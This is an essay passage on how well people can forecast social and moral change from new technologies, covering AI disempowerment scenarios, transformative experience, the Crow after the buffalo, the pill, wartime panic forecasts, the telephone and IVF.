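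Jedlička uses these mechanisms to criticise scenarios of gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe AI replacing people step by step in the economy, culture and government, until institutions no longer serve human interests. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) describes smaller harms that accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that in both accounts feedback only makes matters worse and people hardly resist, and that in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario the decline is much the same everywhere.

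This criticism is fair if the scenarios are predictions of what will happen. It is weaker if they are warnings about what would happen without resistance, since resistance would then mean the warning had worked. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that revolt might fail because AI could strengthen the security forces.

Jedlička's historical examples are better evidence that people will resist a disruptive technology than that resistance will change its course. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. But he acknowledges that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, and both machines spread. A decade without unrest would not refute his forecast, because he says that the timing of a social singularity is hard to predict and that gradual disempowerment might go on for a long time before unrest suddenly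 interrupts it.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a self-fulfilling forecast. They call people "transformationalists" if they believe that AI will transform society, either inevitably (the strong version) or probably (the weak version). If companies and governments are convinced that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, each has a reason to try to build it first. They conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Merton gave a similar example, in which two countries believe that war is inevitable, arm themselves against each other and so help to cause it.

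Fisher and Severini also suggest that earlier forecasts can influence later ones. Bostrom rejected the singularity arguments of Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and based his expectations on expert surveys. But Fisher and Severini think those experts had probably absorbed ideas from the same movement, in which case the surveys were not fully independent evidence.

The comparison with a bank run is limited because depositors can close a bank simply by acting on their belief that it will fail, while companies that believe in AGI can fund research but can't make a particular method work by believing in it. Companies might also race for ordinary profits, and countries for military advantage, without thinking AGI is inevitable.

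The two arguments are compatible, since the same forecast could attract investors and provoke opponents. Evidence for Jedlička's argument would have to show that fear of future AI changed what companies or governments did. He cites hunger strikes in 2025 and attempts reported in 2026 to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. In October 2025, many scientists and public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. These show people acting on expectations, but none by itself changed the course of AI development. He also cites the screenwriters' union, which won rules on the use of AI in 2023, but the writers were mainly protecting their work from tools that already existed.

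A law that stopped a project in 2026 because of what future systems might do would be stronger evidence for his forecast. If restrictions came only from present complaints, such as data centres raising electricity bills, ordinary political resistance would be a simpler explanation. Growing fear of advanced AI would also count against his forecast if investment and deployment continued as before.

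Fisher and Severini think the White House's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, fits the pattern of competition. But a government can want to lead in AI without believing that AGI is inevitable. Better evidence would be companies saying in private that they would slow down if they thought their rivals might do the same. The argument would be weaker if companies that doubted AGI spent just as much on AI as similar companies that expected it, or if companies that expected it delayed their own work while their rivals continued.

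## When a transition changes values and concepts

A forecaster can correctly predict what people will do after a transition and still not understand why it matters to them. Someone in 1895 might have guessed that once most adults drove, old people would resist giving up driving. But to understand why an eighty-year-old might grieve over losing his driving licence, they would have had to know a society in which driving was part of being an independent adult. An oil company estimating petrol sales doesn't need that understanding, but anyone deciding whether such a society is worth building does, because they need to know what will be good or bad for the people who live in it.

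### Paul's vampires

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks you to imagine that you have one chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless but permanent, and modern vampires drink only the blood of cows and chickens. All your friends have accepted, and they say that they would never go back but can't explain what it is like to a mere human.

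Becoming a vampire would be a transformative experience, which Paul defines as having an epistemic part and a personal part. The epistemic part teaches you what something is like, which you could not have learned any other way, and the personal part changes your core preferences and what it is like to be you. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit, normally has only the epistemic part. Paul thinks having a first child has both. The parents' attachment depends on the particular child, whom they can't know when they are deciding, and many parents come to want different things from life.

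She argues that this undermines a common way of making big decisions, which is to imagine each possible future and choose the one you would like best. Decision theory formalizes this by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results for each option. Paul says that if you can't imagine being a parent, you have no value to put into the calculation. She accepts that other people's experience provides some evidence, but finds it unsatisfying to rely on that alone for a decision about your own life.

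Even with perfect evidence, there is a second problem of deciding which preferences to act on. Paul imagines someone who is happily childless and wants to remain so, but who learns from research that she would love being a parent. If she had the child, her preferences would change to favour parenthood. She can know this and still not know whether to act on her present preferences or her later ones. Paul suggests choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become.

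### Evidence from people who have already changed

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that you can estimate how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like. They imagine a funfair with a "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an extremely rare experience. It is reasonable to go in, because entry is free and all of the thousands of people who have gone in say they greatly valued it. Similarly, most people have never been tortured but have excellent reasons to avoid it.

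Dougherty and his co-authors argue that people need not rely on testimony alone. People can plainly see that a dog bounding along a beach is having a good time, although no human knows what it is like to be a dog. They can also reason from similar experiences, as a nursery teacher who loves looking after children might when considering having a child. When the evidence is mixed, the decision becomes a gamble, which decision theory is designed to handle.

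Some experimental evidence supports relying on other people's experience. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues (2009), students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Their predictions were more accurate when they knew only how another student had reacted than when they had information about the date itself, although they expected the opposite. The other person's experience has to be recent, however. Lambert's *Pleasure by Proxy* quotes Gilbert as saying that people are very poor at remembering how happy they were. A speed date is also unlikely to change what anyone wants, so the result may not extend to transitions that do.

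The psychologist Paul Bloom (2019), in *Arguing with the Vampire*, argues that evidence from others matters most when an experience is transformative, because that is when imagination fails. But averages can hide large differences. In a study of 22 countries that he cites, parents in Norway and Hungary were happier than childless people, while parents in the United States had the largest drop in happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher Sarah Moss uses this problem to argue for L. A. Paul's side. If half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, you know that your own chance is 50% only if you can rule out belonging to a group with a different figure.

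An experience may also bias the people who testify about it. Harman (2015), in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony*, considers the objection that parents are glad their particular children exist and may mistake this gladness for evidence that having them made their own lives better. She still thinks it is generally reasonable to trust what people say about the value of their lives.

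These replies largely answer the epistemic part of Paul's argument, but the personal part is harder to answer with testimony. In Bloom's story, a human worries that becoming a vampire would make him think it acceptable to treat people as food. Learning that vampires are content with their morals wouldn't reassure him, since their contentment is part of what he fears. His vampire friend points out that people happily take courses to learn to like jazz. That is a good answer about tastes, but someone who believes his moral views are correct has a reason not to want them to change.

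### From one person to a society

Often, some members of a society go through a transition early and can tell others what it is like. The first car owners could describe driving to their neighbours, and people in a country that industrialised late could visit Manchester. But these reports can mislead, because the value of a technology often depends on how many people have it. A motorist in 1905 could have truthfully described the pleasure of an open road and still misled his neighbours about driving in 1955. In the Mystery Closet, by contrast, later users have the same experience as earlier ones. Early adopters are also unusual, so Moss's problem about groups applies to them.

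Another difference is that a society makes many decisions over time. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that even for individuals, many transformative experiences are gradual and cumulative. When a transition takes decades, each generation can learn from people slightly further along. But nobody has yet lived in the society that will exist after the transition, so favourable reports about each step don't show that people at the start would approve of the outcome.

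Many of the people living after a transition will also have grown up after it, so they will never have changed their minds and will have no earlier preferences to compare with their present ones. This makes one of the replies to Paul more convincing for societies than for individuals. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, much as a government weighs the interests of different citizens. Paul objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that this treats your future self as somebody else. The later members of a society really are other people, so the comparison is apt for them, but it leaves open how much weight they should get and how to find out what they will want.

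### The Crow after the buffalo

Paul's examples involve a choice, but many people have gone through radical change without choosing it. The Crow, or Apsáalooke, hunted buffalo on the northern Plains and fought other tribes to protect their hunting grounds. Near the end of the nineteenth century, the American government pressured them into settling on a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman in the late 1920s. He said that when the buffalo went away, the hearts of his people fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again, and that "after this nothing happened."

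The philosopher Jonathan Lear built his book *Radical Hope* (2006) around that sentence. Charles Taylor explains in a review for The New York Review of Books that Lear takes it somewhat literally, rather than only as an expression of sadness. A Crow warrior could win great honour by planting a coup stick in front of the enemy and defending it to the death. The act forced a rival tribe to recognise a boundary, which mattered to a people whose hunting territory moved with them. Children took their names from famous exploits, and women gained honour from their husbands' deeds.

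Intertribal war ended once the Crow were on the reservation. A man could still push a stick into the ground, but nothing he did with it could count as a brave act, or even as a failed attempt at one. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." Lear compares two reasons someone might be unable to order a buffalo burger. The restaurant may have run out of buffalo, or restaurants may no longer exist, in which case nothing anyone says could count as ordering. He thinks the Crow were in the second situation, and that "nothing happened" may mean that no event could matter any longer by their standards.

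MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict a radically new concept, while Lear's case is about people who lose the use of their old concepts. A Crow man in 1860 who learned that his grandchildren would be farmers would have known what they were going to do, but not what would make one of them admirable.

Plenty Coups nevertheless found a way to plan. He had a dream that foretold the end of the Crow way of life, but also promised that they could survive if they learned by listening to others, as the chickadee does. Lear calls this radical hope, meaning hope for something good that the person doesn't yet have the concepts to describe. His plans were still definite. Plenty Coups allied with the United States against rival tribes, encouraged young people to study, and led delegations to Washington that helped the Crow keep large areas of land. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought it dishonourable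 to cooperate. Lear says both men deserve respect, but Taylor thinks the book shows that Plenty Coups was more realistic.

There are several reasons to doubt Lear's reading of the sentence. Linderman worked through interpreters, although the Montana Historical Society says he always checked their translations using sign language. A 1930s reader could also have taken the words as a way of ending the story. Time's *Aborigine*, a review of Linderman's book, says only that Plenty Coups stopped his story with the passing of the buffalo. Lear doesn't claim to know what Plenty Coups meant. In the University of Notre Dame interview *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he says he was asking what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was saying something true.

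Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear confuses a way of life becoming impossible with its becoming unintelligible. Someone whose lover has died still understands the love and longs to have it back, whereas someone who has fallen out of love may no longer understand the attraction. Both of Lear's burger examples show something becoming impossible, since people could still miss restaurants after the last one closed. The part of Plenty Coups's statement about fallen hearts also sounds more like grief than incomprehension. If so, the Crow could still explain their old values but no longer had a way to live by them.

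The concept of counting coups also acquired a new use. Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, after a year of struggle over how to present her people's history. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear says that Plenty Coups could never have imagined this use of the term, but would have understood it if he had lived to see it. This suggests that concepts can survive a transition by changing in ways that people may be unable to predict.

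Technology was only part of why the Crow lost their way of life. Ostler (1999), in *They Regard Their Passing As Wakan*, writes that white Americans would have blamed the disappearance of the buffalo on railways, better firearms, the trade in hides, greedy hunters and government policy. Conquest confined the Crow to a reservation and stopped their wars. Their earlier experience with horses, which reached them in the eighteenth century, is better evidence of what happens when people adopt a technology for themselves. Horses changed how the Crow hunted, travelled and fought, but their idea of bravery survived and found a new application. Stealing a horse tied to a lodge in an enemy camp became one of the ways to count coup.

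### The pill and technomoral change

Technomoral change is change in moral beliefs and practices that a technology helps cause. The Dutch researchers Tsjalling Swierstra, Marianne Boenink and Dirk Stemerding developed the idea because people who assess a new technology usually judge its future effects by present morals. If the technology alters those morals, the people who live with it may judge the same effects differently.

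An assessor in 1955 forecasting the effects of the contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, might have counted smaller families as the main benefit and more sex outside marriage as a serious harm. In Gallup polls, about two-thirds of Americans said in 1969 that sex before marriage was wrong, but only about half said so in 1973. The assessor could therefore have predicted people's behaviour correctly and still counted as a harm something that many of those affected did not see as one.

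The same assessor would probably have missed a large benefit. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in 2002 that when changes in state law made it easier for young unmarried women to get the pill, more of them married later and trained for professions such as law and medicine. Few people in 1955 would have thought to ask how a contraceptive would affect law school enrollment. The pill also created new responsibilities. Once a reliable way to prevent pregnancy existed, people could blame a woman for not using it, and men could more easily treat contraception as her job.

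The pill was only part of the cause. Sexual behaviour had been changing for decades, and the women's movement and the courts helped decide who could use the pill. Not every moral authority adapted. John Rock, a Catholic doctor who helped develop the pill, hoped his church would accept it, but Pope Paul VI rejected it in 1968. Many Catholics used it anyway. Attitudes to test-tube babies also softened later, though people's worries about them were different.

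Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding anticipate such changes by writing scenarios in steps. They describe existing moral views, introduce the technology, work out what people would argue about, and consider how the arguments might end. They use the outcome as the starting point for the next technology. This is more realistic than assuming that morals stay fixed, but each step depends on a guess about who wins an argument, so errors can accumulate.

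### Which changes in values are realistic

The philosopher John Danaher proposed a more systematic approach in 2021, called axiological futurism after axiology, the study of value. According to Hopster's *Future value change*, Danaher wants to map the value systems that people might come to hold. These systems can differ over what is good or bad, whose interests matter, which values take priority, and how people should distribute good things. A society might care a lot or a little about equal opportunity, and a lot or a little about equal outcomes, which makes four possibilities for equality alone.

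The full map would be far too large to use. Danaher's example of a useless entry is a society that recognises only one good, the pleasure of scratching one's knees. He suggests narrowing the possibilities with evidence from psychology, history and existing cultures, and with philosophers' lists of basic goods such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and health. Hopster accepts most of this but thinks a fixed list of goods is too restrictive. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and he doesn't think it reduces to anything on the list. People in 1900 didn't organise their moral thinking around sustainability, even if it can be described as a concern for the health and comfort of later generations.

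Hopster considers a change a realistic possibility if it is compatible with what we know and there is some positive reason to think it could happen, such as a plausible mechanism or a similar change in the past. He expects many values to change in response to new problems, and recommends looking for practices that people may start or stop treating as moral matters. In England, for example, birth outside marriage carried a heavy moral stigma until the early twentieth century and now carries almost none.

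Another of Hopster's examples is the decline of chastity as a value. Suppose that a forecaster in 1955 knew about research on a contraceptive pill and asked whether Americans might stop condemning sex before marriage. This change would have passed Hopster's test. Nothing known at the time ruled it out. It had a mechanism, because one purpose of the rule against premarital sex was to prevent births that left women and children in poverty, and the pill would make those births easier to avoid. It also had a partial precedent. In 1953 the biologist Alfred Kinsey had reported that about half of the women he interviewed had had sex before marriage, which suggested that practice had already moved away from the rule.

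However, a moral backlash would also have passed the test. Legislators who feared promiscuity might have kept the pill from unmarried women, and they had a precedent in the 1873 federal law that banned mailing contraceptives. The test can therefore give a forecaster reason to take the decline of chastity seriously, but not to expect it. Hopster would not count this as a failure, because he thinks trying to estimate the odds of such changes may be futile. Finding a mechanism for a change is also easier when we know the change took place.

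Sustainability is a harder case, because someone first has to think of it. The mechanism was available by 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would run short of cheap coal. But Hopster's test only assesses possibilities that someone has already proposed, so it doesn't identify those for which nobody has a concept.

When there are too many realistic changes to consider, Hopster recommends concentrating on those that would do the most harm. He takes this from climate science, where planners may need to prepare for an overturning of the Gulf Stream even if scientists consider it highly unlikely this century. Flooding and crop failure will still be bad in 2090, but people's views of which value changes are harmful may have changed by then. In 1955, many assessors would have ranked the decline of chastity among the greatest moral risks. Hopster's advice to make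 designs adaptable avoids some of this difficulty, because an engineer can leave room for later changes without deciding in advance which values are right.

### Changes without a precedent

Hopster's method relies on history, but the historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon doubts that history can be used this way for some of the changes people now expect. In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), he argues that since the Second World War people have increasingly expected changes that would bring about something new instead of continuing an earlier development. His examples include nuclear war, human-caused climate change and the creation of beings more capable than humans. Koselleck's modern Europeans also expected a future very different from the past, but they could still see it as the next part of a story about progress. Simon thinks no such story leads to the changes he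 describes.

One reply is that earlier changes also seemed unprecedented to people living through them. In 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville complained in his work on the spread of democracy that "the past has ceased to throw its light upon the future". Sixteen years later, he published a history of the French Revolution. He argued that much of the centralised government the Revolution seemed to create had already existed under the kings, a continuity he found only by studying the archives after the event.

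This shows that a feeling of unprecedented change is weak evidence that the change has no precedent, but not that people can find the precedent in time to use it. Simon could also answer that France still had French people to write its history after 1789, whereas some of the changes he has in mind might leave no humans, or none who resemble us. Past transitions can't rule this out, because every transition that historians have studied left someone to study it.

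A change can also be new in some respects and familiar in others. No industrial society has lived through several degrees of global warming, but Hopster notes that the geological record contains evidence of mass extinctions, rapid shifts in temperature and large rises in sea level. Scientists can use this record to judge what the climate might do, but it does not show what people would come to value in a much hotter world. The closest evidence for that is still the behaviour of much smaller societies that lost their land or livelihood.

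## What people expected of earlier technologies, and what happened

We can compare written forecasts of some past transitions with what happened. A forecaster can be wrong about what a technology will do, what people will use it for, or how they will react to it. Industrialisation, the bombing of cities, the telephone and test-tube babies are well documented, and forecasters made different mistakes in each case.

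### Growth that was expected to stop

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo published their main works between 1776 and 1821, while Britain was becoming the first industrial country. All three expected limited land to end growth. Smith wrote that a country could acquire only the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and position allowed, and that wages and profits would then both be low. He suspected that China had reached this stationary state long before.

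Malthus argued in 1798 that population could double every 25 years, while food production could at best grow by a fixed amount in each 25-year period. If both start at 1, after two centuries population could reach 256 but food only 9, so hunger, disease or late marriage would have to hold population down.

Ricardo expected growth to stop as farming spread to poorer land. Suppose a farm worker produces ten sacks of grain a year on the best land, eight on middling land and six on poor land, and needs five to feed a family. While there is enough of the best land, each worker leaves the farmer a profit of five sacks. As the population grows, farmers have to use middling land, where the profit is three. The profit on the best land also falls to three, because farmers compete for it and the landlord can charge two sacks in rent. Once farmers need the poor land, profit is one sack everywhere and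 there is little reason to invest. Ricardo thought that better farming methods and imported grain could delay this, and that Britain was still a long way from that point.

The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that this reasoning was correct for every economy the three men knew. In what he called an organic economy, land supplies nearly everything, including food, wool, timber, fodder for horses and firewood. Coal removed that limit because it held the energy of plants that had grown over millions of years. An acre of woodland yields about as much heat in a year as a ton of coal. By Wrigley's estimates, replacing England's coal with firewood would have taken about a third of the country's land in 1800 and more than all of it by 1850.

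Adam Smith had noticed that British manufacturers gathered in the coal districts, but he attributed this to the cost of keeping workers warm. James Watt's improved steam engine went into commercial use in 1776, the year Smith published *The Wealth of Nations*. An observer at the time could have known about both coal and steam, but had no example of an economy that had escaped the limits of its land. The Dutch had grown rich earlier and then their growth had slowed, so Britain's growth looked like another advance of the same kind.

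Great Britain's population rose from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901, and wages bought much more by the end of that period. The economists were wrong mainly about the technology, because they greatly underestimated how much people could produce with fossil fuel. Malthus was also wrong about how people would respond in the long run. He expected better-fed people to keep having large families, and the same assumption later made the population forecast of 1960 fail.

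Ricardo did better on the narrower question of whether machinery could hurt workers. He had believed that it benefited every class, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying that workers' fear of it was "not founded on prejudice and error". He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes £2,000 profit. One year he has half of his men build a machine, so the other half produce only £7,500 worth of food and other necessities instead of the usual £15,000. After taking his £2,000 profit, he has £5,500 left for wages the next year. His profit is unchanged, but more than half of his workers lose their jobs.

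Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery, because he thought that employers would introduce it gradually and that capital would otherwise go abroad. Britain's handloom weavers suffered much as he had feared workers would. Their number fell from roughly 240,000 in the 1820s to about 40,000 by 1850, and their wages collapsed. Employment in the country as a whole kept growing, but this did little to help older weavers.

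### Panic under the bombs

In 1924 the British Air Staff assumed that each ton of bombs dropped on a city would kill or injure fifty people. In *Problems of Social Policy*, the official history of Britain's wartime social services, Titmuss (1950) traced this figure to 16 night raids on London in 1917–18, which caused 1,088 casualties with an estimated 21 tons of bombs. He notes in the chapter *The Expected Consequences* that two of the raids accounted for over 40% of the casualties. The total included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells.

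By 1937 most senior officials in the British civil departments no longer knew where their figure for casualties per ton of bombs came from, but they kept using it. The expected casualties rose with estimates of German air power, and one committee was eventually planning for 600,000 dead in sixty days. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

In 1938 a group of psychiatrists from London's teaching hospitals and clinics told the ministry that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Given the government's own estimates of physical casualties, this would have meant 3–4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. The police asked for 17,000 soldiers to help control the crowds they expected to flee London.

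Titmuss searched thousands of official papers and found little basis for the fear of panic except instinct. As many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in the underground on one night in 1918, and officials took this as a sign of weak nerves. Psychiatrists often relied on observations of servicemen in the First World War, and sometimes only of men whose behaviour had seemed abnormal. In May 1939 Professor Mira, a psychiatrist in Barcelona, provided better evidence. He reported no marked increase in acute mental illness during the Spanish Civil War, although the city had been bombed repeatedly.

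The chapters *Arithmetic of Stress* and *Argument of Strain* allow a comparison with what happened.

| | Expected before the war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities in 1940–41 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
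| Psychiatric cases | 3–4 million in six months | Fewer patients with neurotic illness at hospitals and clinics during the raids |

The casualty forecasts were mainly wrong about the technology and the enemy's ability to use it. The psychiatric forecast, which was wrong about how people would react, missed by a much larger margin. Suicide among women fell by about a fifth, and convictions for drunkenness by more than half. In November 1940, after two months of heavy raids, six in ten people in central London were sleeping in their own homes.

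Some behaviour that looked like panic had a sensible purpose. In 1941 thousands of people walked out of Plymouth, Hull and other cities every evening to sleep in the countryside. Government researchers found that they missed no more work than people who stayed, unless their homes were badly damaged. Titmuss thought civilians had some advantages over soldiers, since they could stay with their families and adapt more freely. The most common sign of psychological disturbance was bed-wetting, mainly by children evacuated without their parents.

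Officials also overlooked the more ordinary problem of homelessness and had made little provision for it. For every civilian the bombs killed, 35 lost the use of their homes, at least for a time. About 2.25 million people were homeless at some point before June 1941.

The fall in recorded neurosis may partly reflect what doctors and officials chose to record. Jones, Woolven and Wessely, in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little evidence that admissions for formal mental illness rose appreciably, but they note that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital. They also leave open whether stress caused more physical complaints, such as indigestion without an ulcer. Croft (2016) argues that government policy on health and pensions helped create the story that the war caused few psychological disorders among civilians. These are good reasons to doubt that people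 came through unharmed, but much weaker reasons to think that doctors overlooked millions of cases of acute panic.

Gloomy forecasts may also have helped prevent what they predicted. Titmuss credits shelters and voluntary evacuation with making the raids easier to bear, partly because people knew they could leave. But more people left London around the outbreak of war, when they expected bombs, than during the nine months of heavy raids, so those least able to cope may already have gone.

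Later research suggests that the British were not unusual. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of fires, earthquakes, hurricanes and other emergencies, and found that panic is rare and that survivors commonly help one another. Drury and colleagues think a shared danger leads strangers to see themselves as one group. In a survey of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile, people who identified more with others affected were more likely to give emotional support. There are exceptions, including some evacuations in which everyone acted alone. This solidarity usually fades after a few weeks, according to *Social movements and collective behavior*, a 2023 review, so it may be a poor guide to changes that take decades.

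Belief in panic persists despite this evidence. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, report studies in which emergency workers believed such myths about as strongly as the public, or more strongly. An official who expects panic may withhold a warning and put people in greater danger. However, only one of the 21 works they reviewed directly compared the strategies that believers and non-believers preferred, so it is uncertain how much these beliefs affect decisions.

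### What the telephone was for

Some early forecasts about the telephone were very good. In 1878, when most telephones connected only two places, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors describing wires that would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office, which could connect any two of them. He also expected lines between cities. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected hundreds of such predictions in his 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*. He concluded that the best came from people who understood the technology and had to find customers for it. Journalists and reformers did worse. Some expected the telephone to defeat crime.

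Elon University lists many of the predictions Pool recorded. People said that the telephone would take business from the post, help doctors, the police and criminals, and let people move out of cities. Some of these sound contradictory, but all were partly right. Pool argued that the telephone helped suburbs spread and made skyscrapers practical, since offices on the upper floors no longer had to send messengers up and down. Others failed completely, such as the world telephone system that would join all people in one brotherhood, imagined by John J. Carty, an AT&T engineer who correctly thought wireless telephony was possible.

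The telephone industry failed to foresee that social conversation would be one of the main uses of its product. The sociologist Claude Fischer, who wrote about this in *America Calling*, says in WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator* that telephone companies discouraged "idle chatter" for about half a century. They printed notices in directories telling customers to be brief and businesslike. Most of the early managers came from the telegraph industry. People used the telegraph for short, important messages, and the managers assumed they would use the telephone the same way.

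Telephone companies had evidence that customers wanted to use the phone to chat. Smithsonian Magazine describes a 1909 survey in which a telephone manager classified 30% of calls as "idle gossip", lasting seven and a half minutes on average. He saw this as a misuse to be stopped. He had some reason to, because several households often shared a line and a long conversation kept the others off it. But companies could have charged for longer calls or built more lines.

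Telephone companies changed their approach to social calls in the 1920s, when the car was spreading faster than the telephone. In 1920 more American farms had a telephone than a car, but by 1930 far more had a car. New managers with experience in marketing and journalism saw that people bought cars largely for pleasure. One told a private conference that suppressing social calls was like carmakers telling customers not to drive on Sundays.

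This error about how people would use the telephone limits Pool's conclusion. People who knew both the technology and the market could foresee the network and who would want to join it, but they were poor at predicting what customers would say to one another. They could have learned more about that by listening to calls than by studying the telegraph.

### Test-tube babies

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England on 25 July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. Nine years earlier, a Harris poll had found that most Americans thought conceiving babies this way was against God's will. Within weeks of the birth, 60% of Americans told Gallup they favoured the procedure, and just over half said they would consider it if they could not otherwise have a child.

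Several experts also expected trouble. At a 1971 symposium in Washington, James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, told the IVF pioneer Robert Edwards that he would have to accept infanticide, because some of the babies would be badly damaged. Watson later warned a congressional committee that there would be political and moral uproar around the world if doctors succeeded. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued that the experiments were wrong because nobody could show beforehand that they were safe for the child. In 1971, Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards and his colleague Patrick Steptoe.

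More than ten million children have since been born through IVF. Most are healthy, though the early practice of transferring several embryos at once led to many risky births of twins and triplets. Watson was wrong about both the technology and the scale of the reaction. Kass's argument is harder to judge, because it concerned which risks doctors had a right to take given the evidence in 1971, and a good outcome doesn't settle that.

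Critics who thought IVF would lead to further changes in reproduction were often right. It made possible surrogate mothers with no genetic link to the child, genetic screening of embryos and large stores of frozen embryos. Some of the moral conflict has lasted. The Catholic Church still rejects IVF, and in 2024 several Alabama clinics paused treatment after the state's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under a wrongful death law.

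The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of how far opinion moved. The change is still large enough to raise the question of what the 1969 poll measured. Few respondents could have known much about IVF, and people will give opinions on things they know nothing about. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third offered a view.

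People surveyed about an unfamiliar technology react mainly to how it is described. The phrase "test-tube baby" suggested a child growing in a laboratory, but newspapers in 1978 showed an ordinary baby with delighted parents. Respondents are also judging what other people should do, which is different from deciding whether to use the only treatment that might give them a child.

A survey taken before people have seen a technology used can still help forecast their early response. It can show whether a ban would be popular and which words frighten people. Early opposition can also have lasting effects, as it did with IVF in the United States, where it helped keep the federal government from funding research for years, so clinics developed largely with private money. But survey answers don't reliably predict what the same people will think after they have seen the technology used.

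A forecaster in 1970 could have found better evidence in donor insemination. In 1948 a commission appointed by the Archbishop of Canterbury had recommended making it a crime, but doctors kept offering it and couples kept asking for it. This suggested that many people who wanted children would accept a medical procedure that moral authorities condemned.

Familiarity doesn't always lead to acceptance. Genetically modified food went on sale in Europe in the 1990s, but most people in the European Union's 2010 survey still opposed its development. IVF gave some families children they badly wanted, whereas shoppers could see little benefit in a modified tomato. Someone who had concluded from the response to Louise Brown's birth that people always come to accept new technologies would have been wrong about genetically modified food.

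### An ethics review before farming

Starting with the Human Genome Project, governments have paid for studies of the ethical, legal and social implications of new technologies. In *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), Bostrom suggests asking how well such studies would have done if people had carried them out before much earlier technological revolutions.

Bostrom's oldest example is farming. A committee of hunter-gatherers assessing the first crops eleven thousand years ago might have noticed that farmers worked hard and ate a less varied diet, and he notes that nutrition and quality of life did decline at first. A committee concerned with its grandchildren's welfare could reasonably have advised against farming. It could not have considered cities, writing or science, which depended on the denser populations that farming could feed. It also could not have enforced its advice,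 because a neighbouring group that took up farming would soon have outnumbered its own.

People in Mainz in about 1450 could have predicted that Johannes Gutenberg's printing press would make books cheaper and leave less work for scribes. They might even have worried about heresy, but they would probably have expected the Church to benefit, and Gutenberg did print indulgences for it. Seventy years later, printers spread Martin Luther's attacks on indulgences across Germany. Bostrom points out that *Mein Kampf* was also printed on an improved version of Gutenberg's press.

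He concludes that assessors should be more modest about predicting long-term effects and should look for effects they tend to overlook, such as changes in culture, the balance of power, people's preferences and population size. Above all, he thinks they should consider what further technologies an invention will make possible. He also suggests paying more attention to the institutions that gather information and make decisions, because these can respond to effects that nobody predicted.

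Bostrom (2007) names two other difficulties in *Technological revolutions*. It is unclear how far anyone can steer such a revolution, and the revolution may change culture, and perhaps human nature, as well as material conditions. For example, the committee in Mainz would have considered the Reformation a catastrophe, but many of its members' descendants were proud Protestants.

His advice would have helped more in some of the four cases than in others. Asking what coal and steam might make possible could have led Ricardo to doubt the stationary state. But the officials who planned for air raids were already thinking about morale, social order and the survival of the government. They needed better evidence about how people behave in danger, which a longer list of effects would not have given them.

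The thought experiment also depends on simplified history. The people who ran the project that became the internet said its purpose was to let researchers share computers, but Bostrom repeats the common account that the American military developed the network so that it would survive a nuclear attack. If we can misremember why people built something in the 1960s, we should be careful about what we think a committee in 1450 could have foreseen.

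### Whether famous failures are typical

Historians and journalists are more likely to write about a forecast if it failed in an interesting way. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) describes how William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in 1876, which became known as the worst decision in American business history. Nobody remembers the inventions he was right to refuse, and without knowing how many there were, we can't tell whether he was a poor judge of technology. He also changed his mind quickly, and by 1878 Western Union had hired Thomas Edison to improve the telephone and was competing with Bell.

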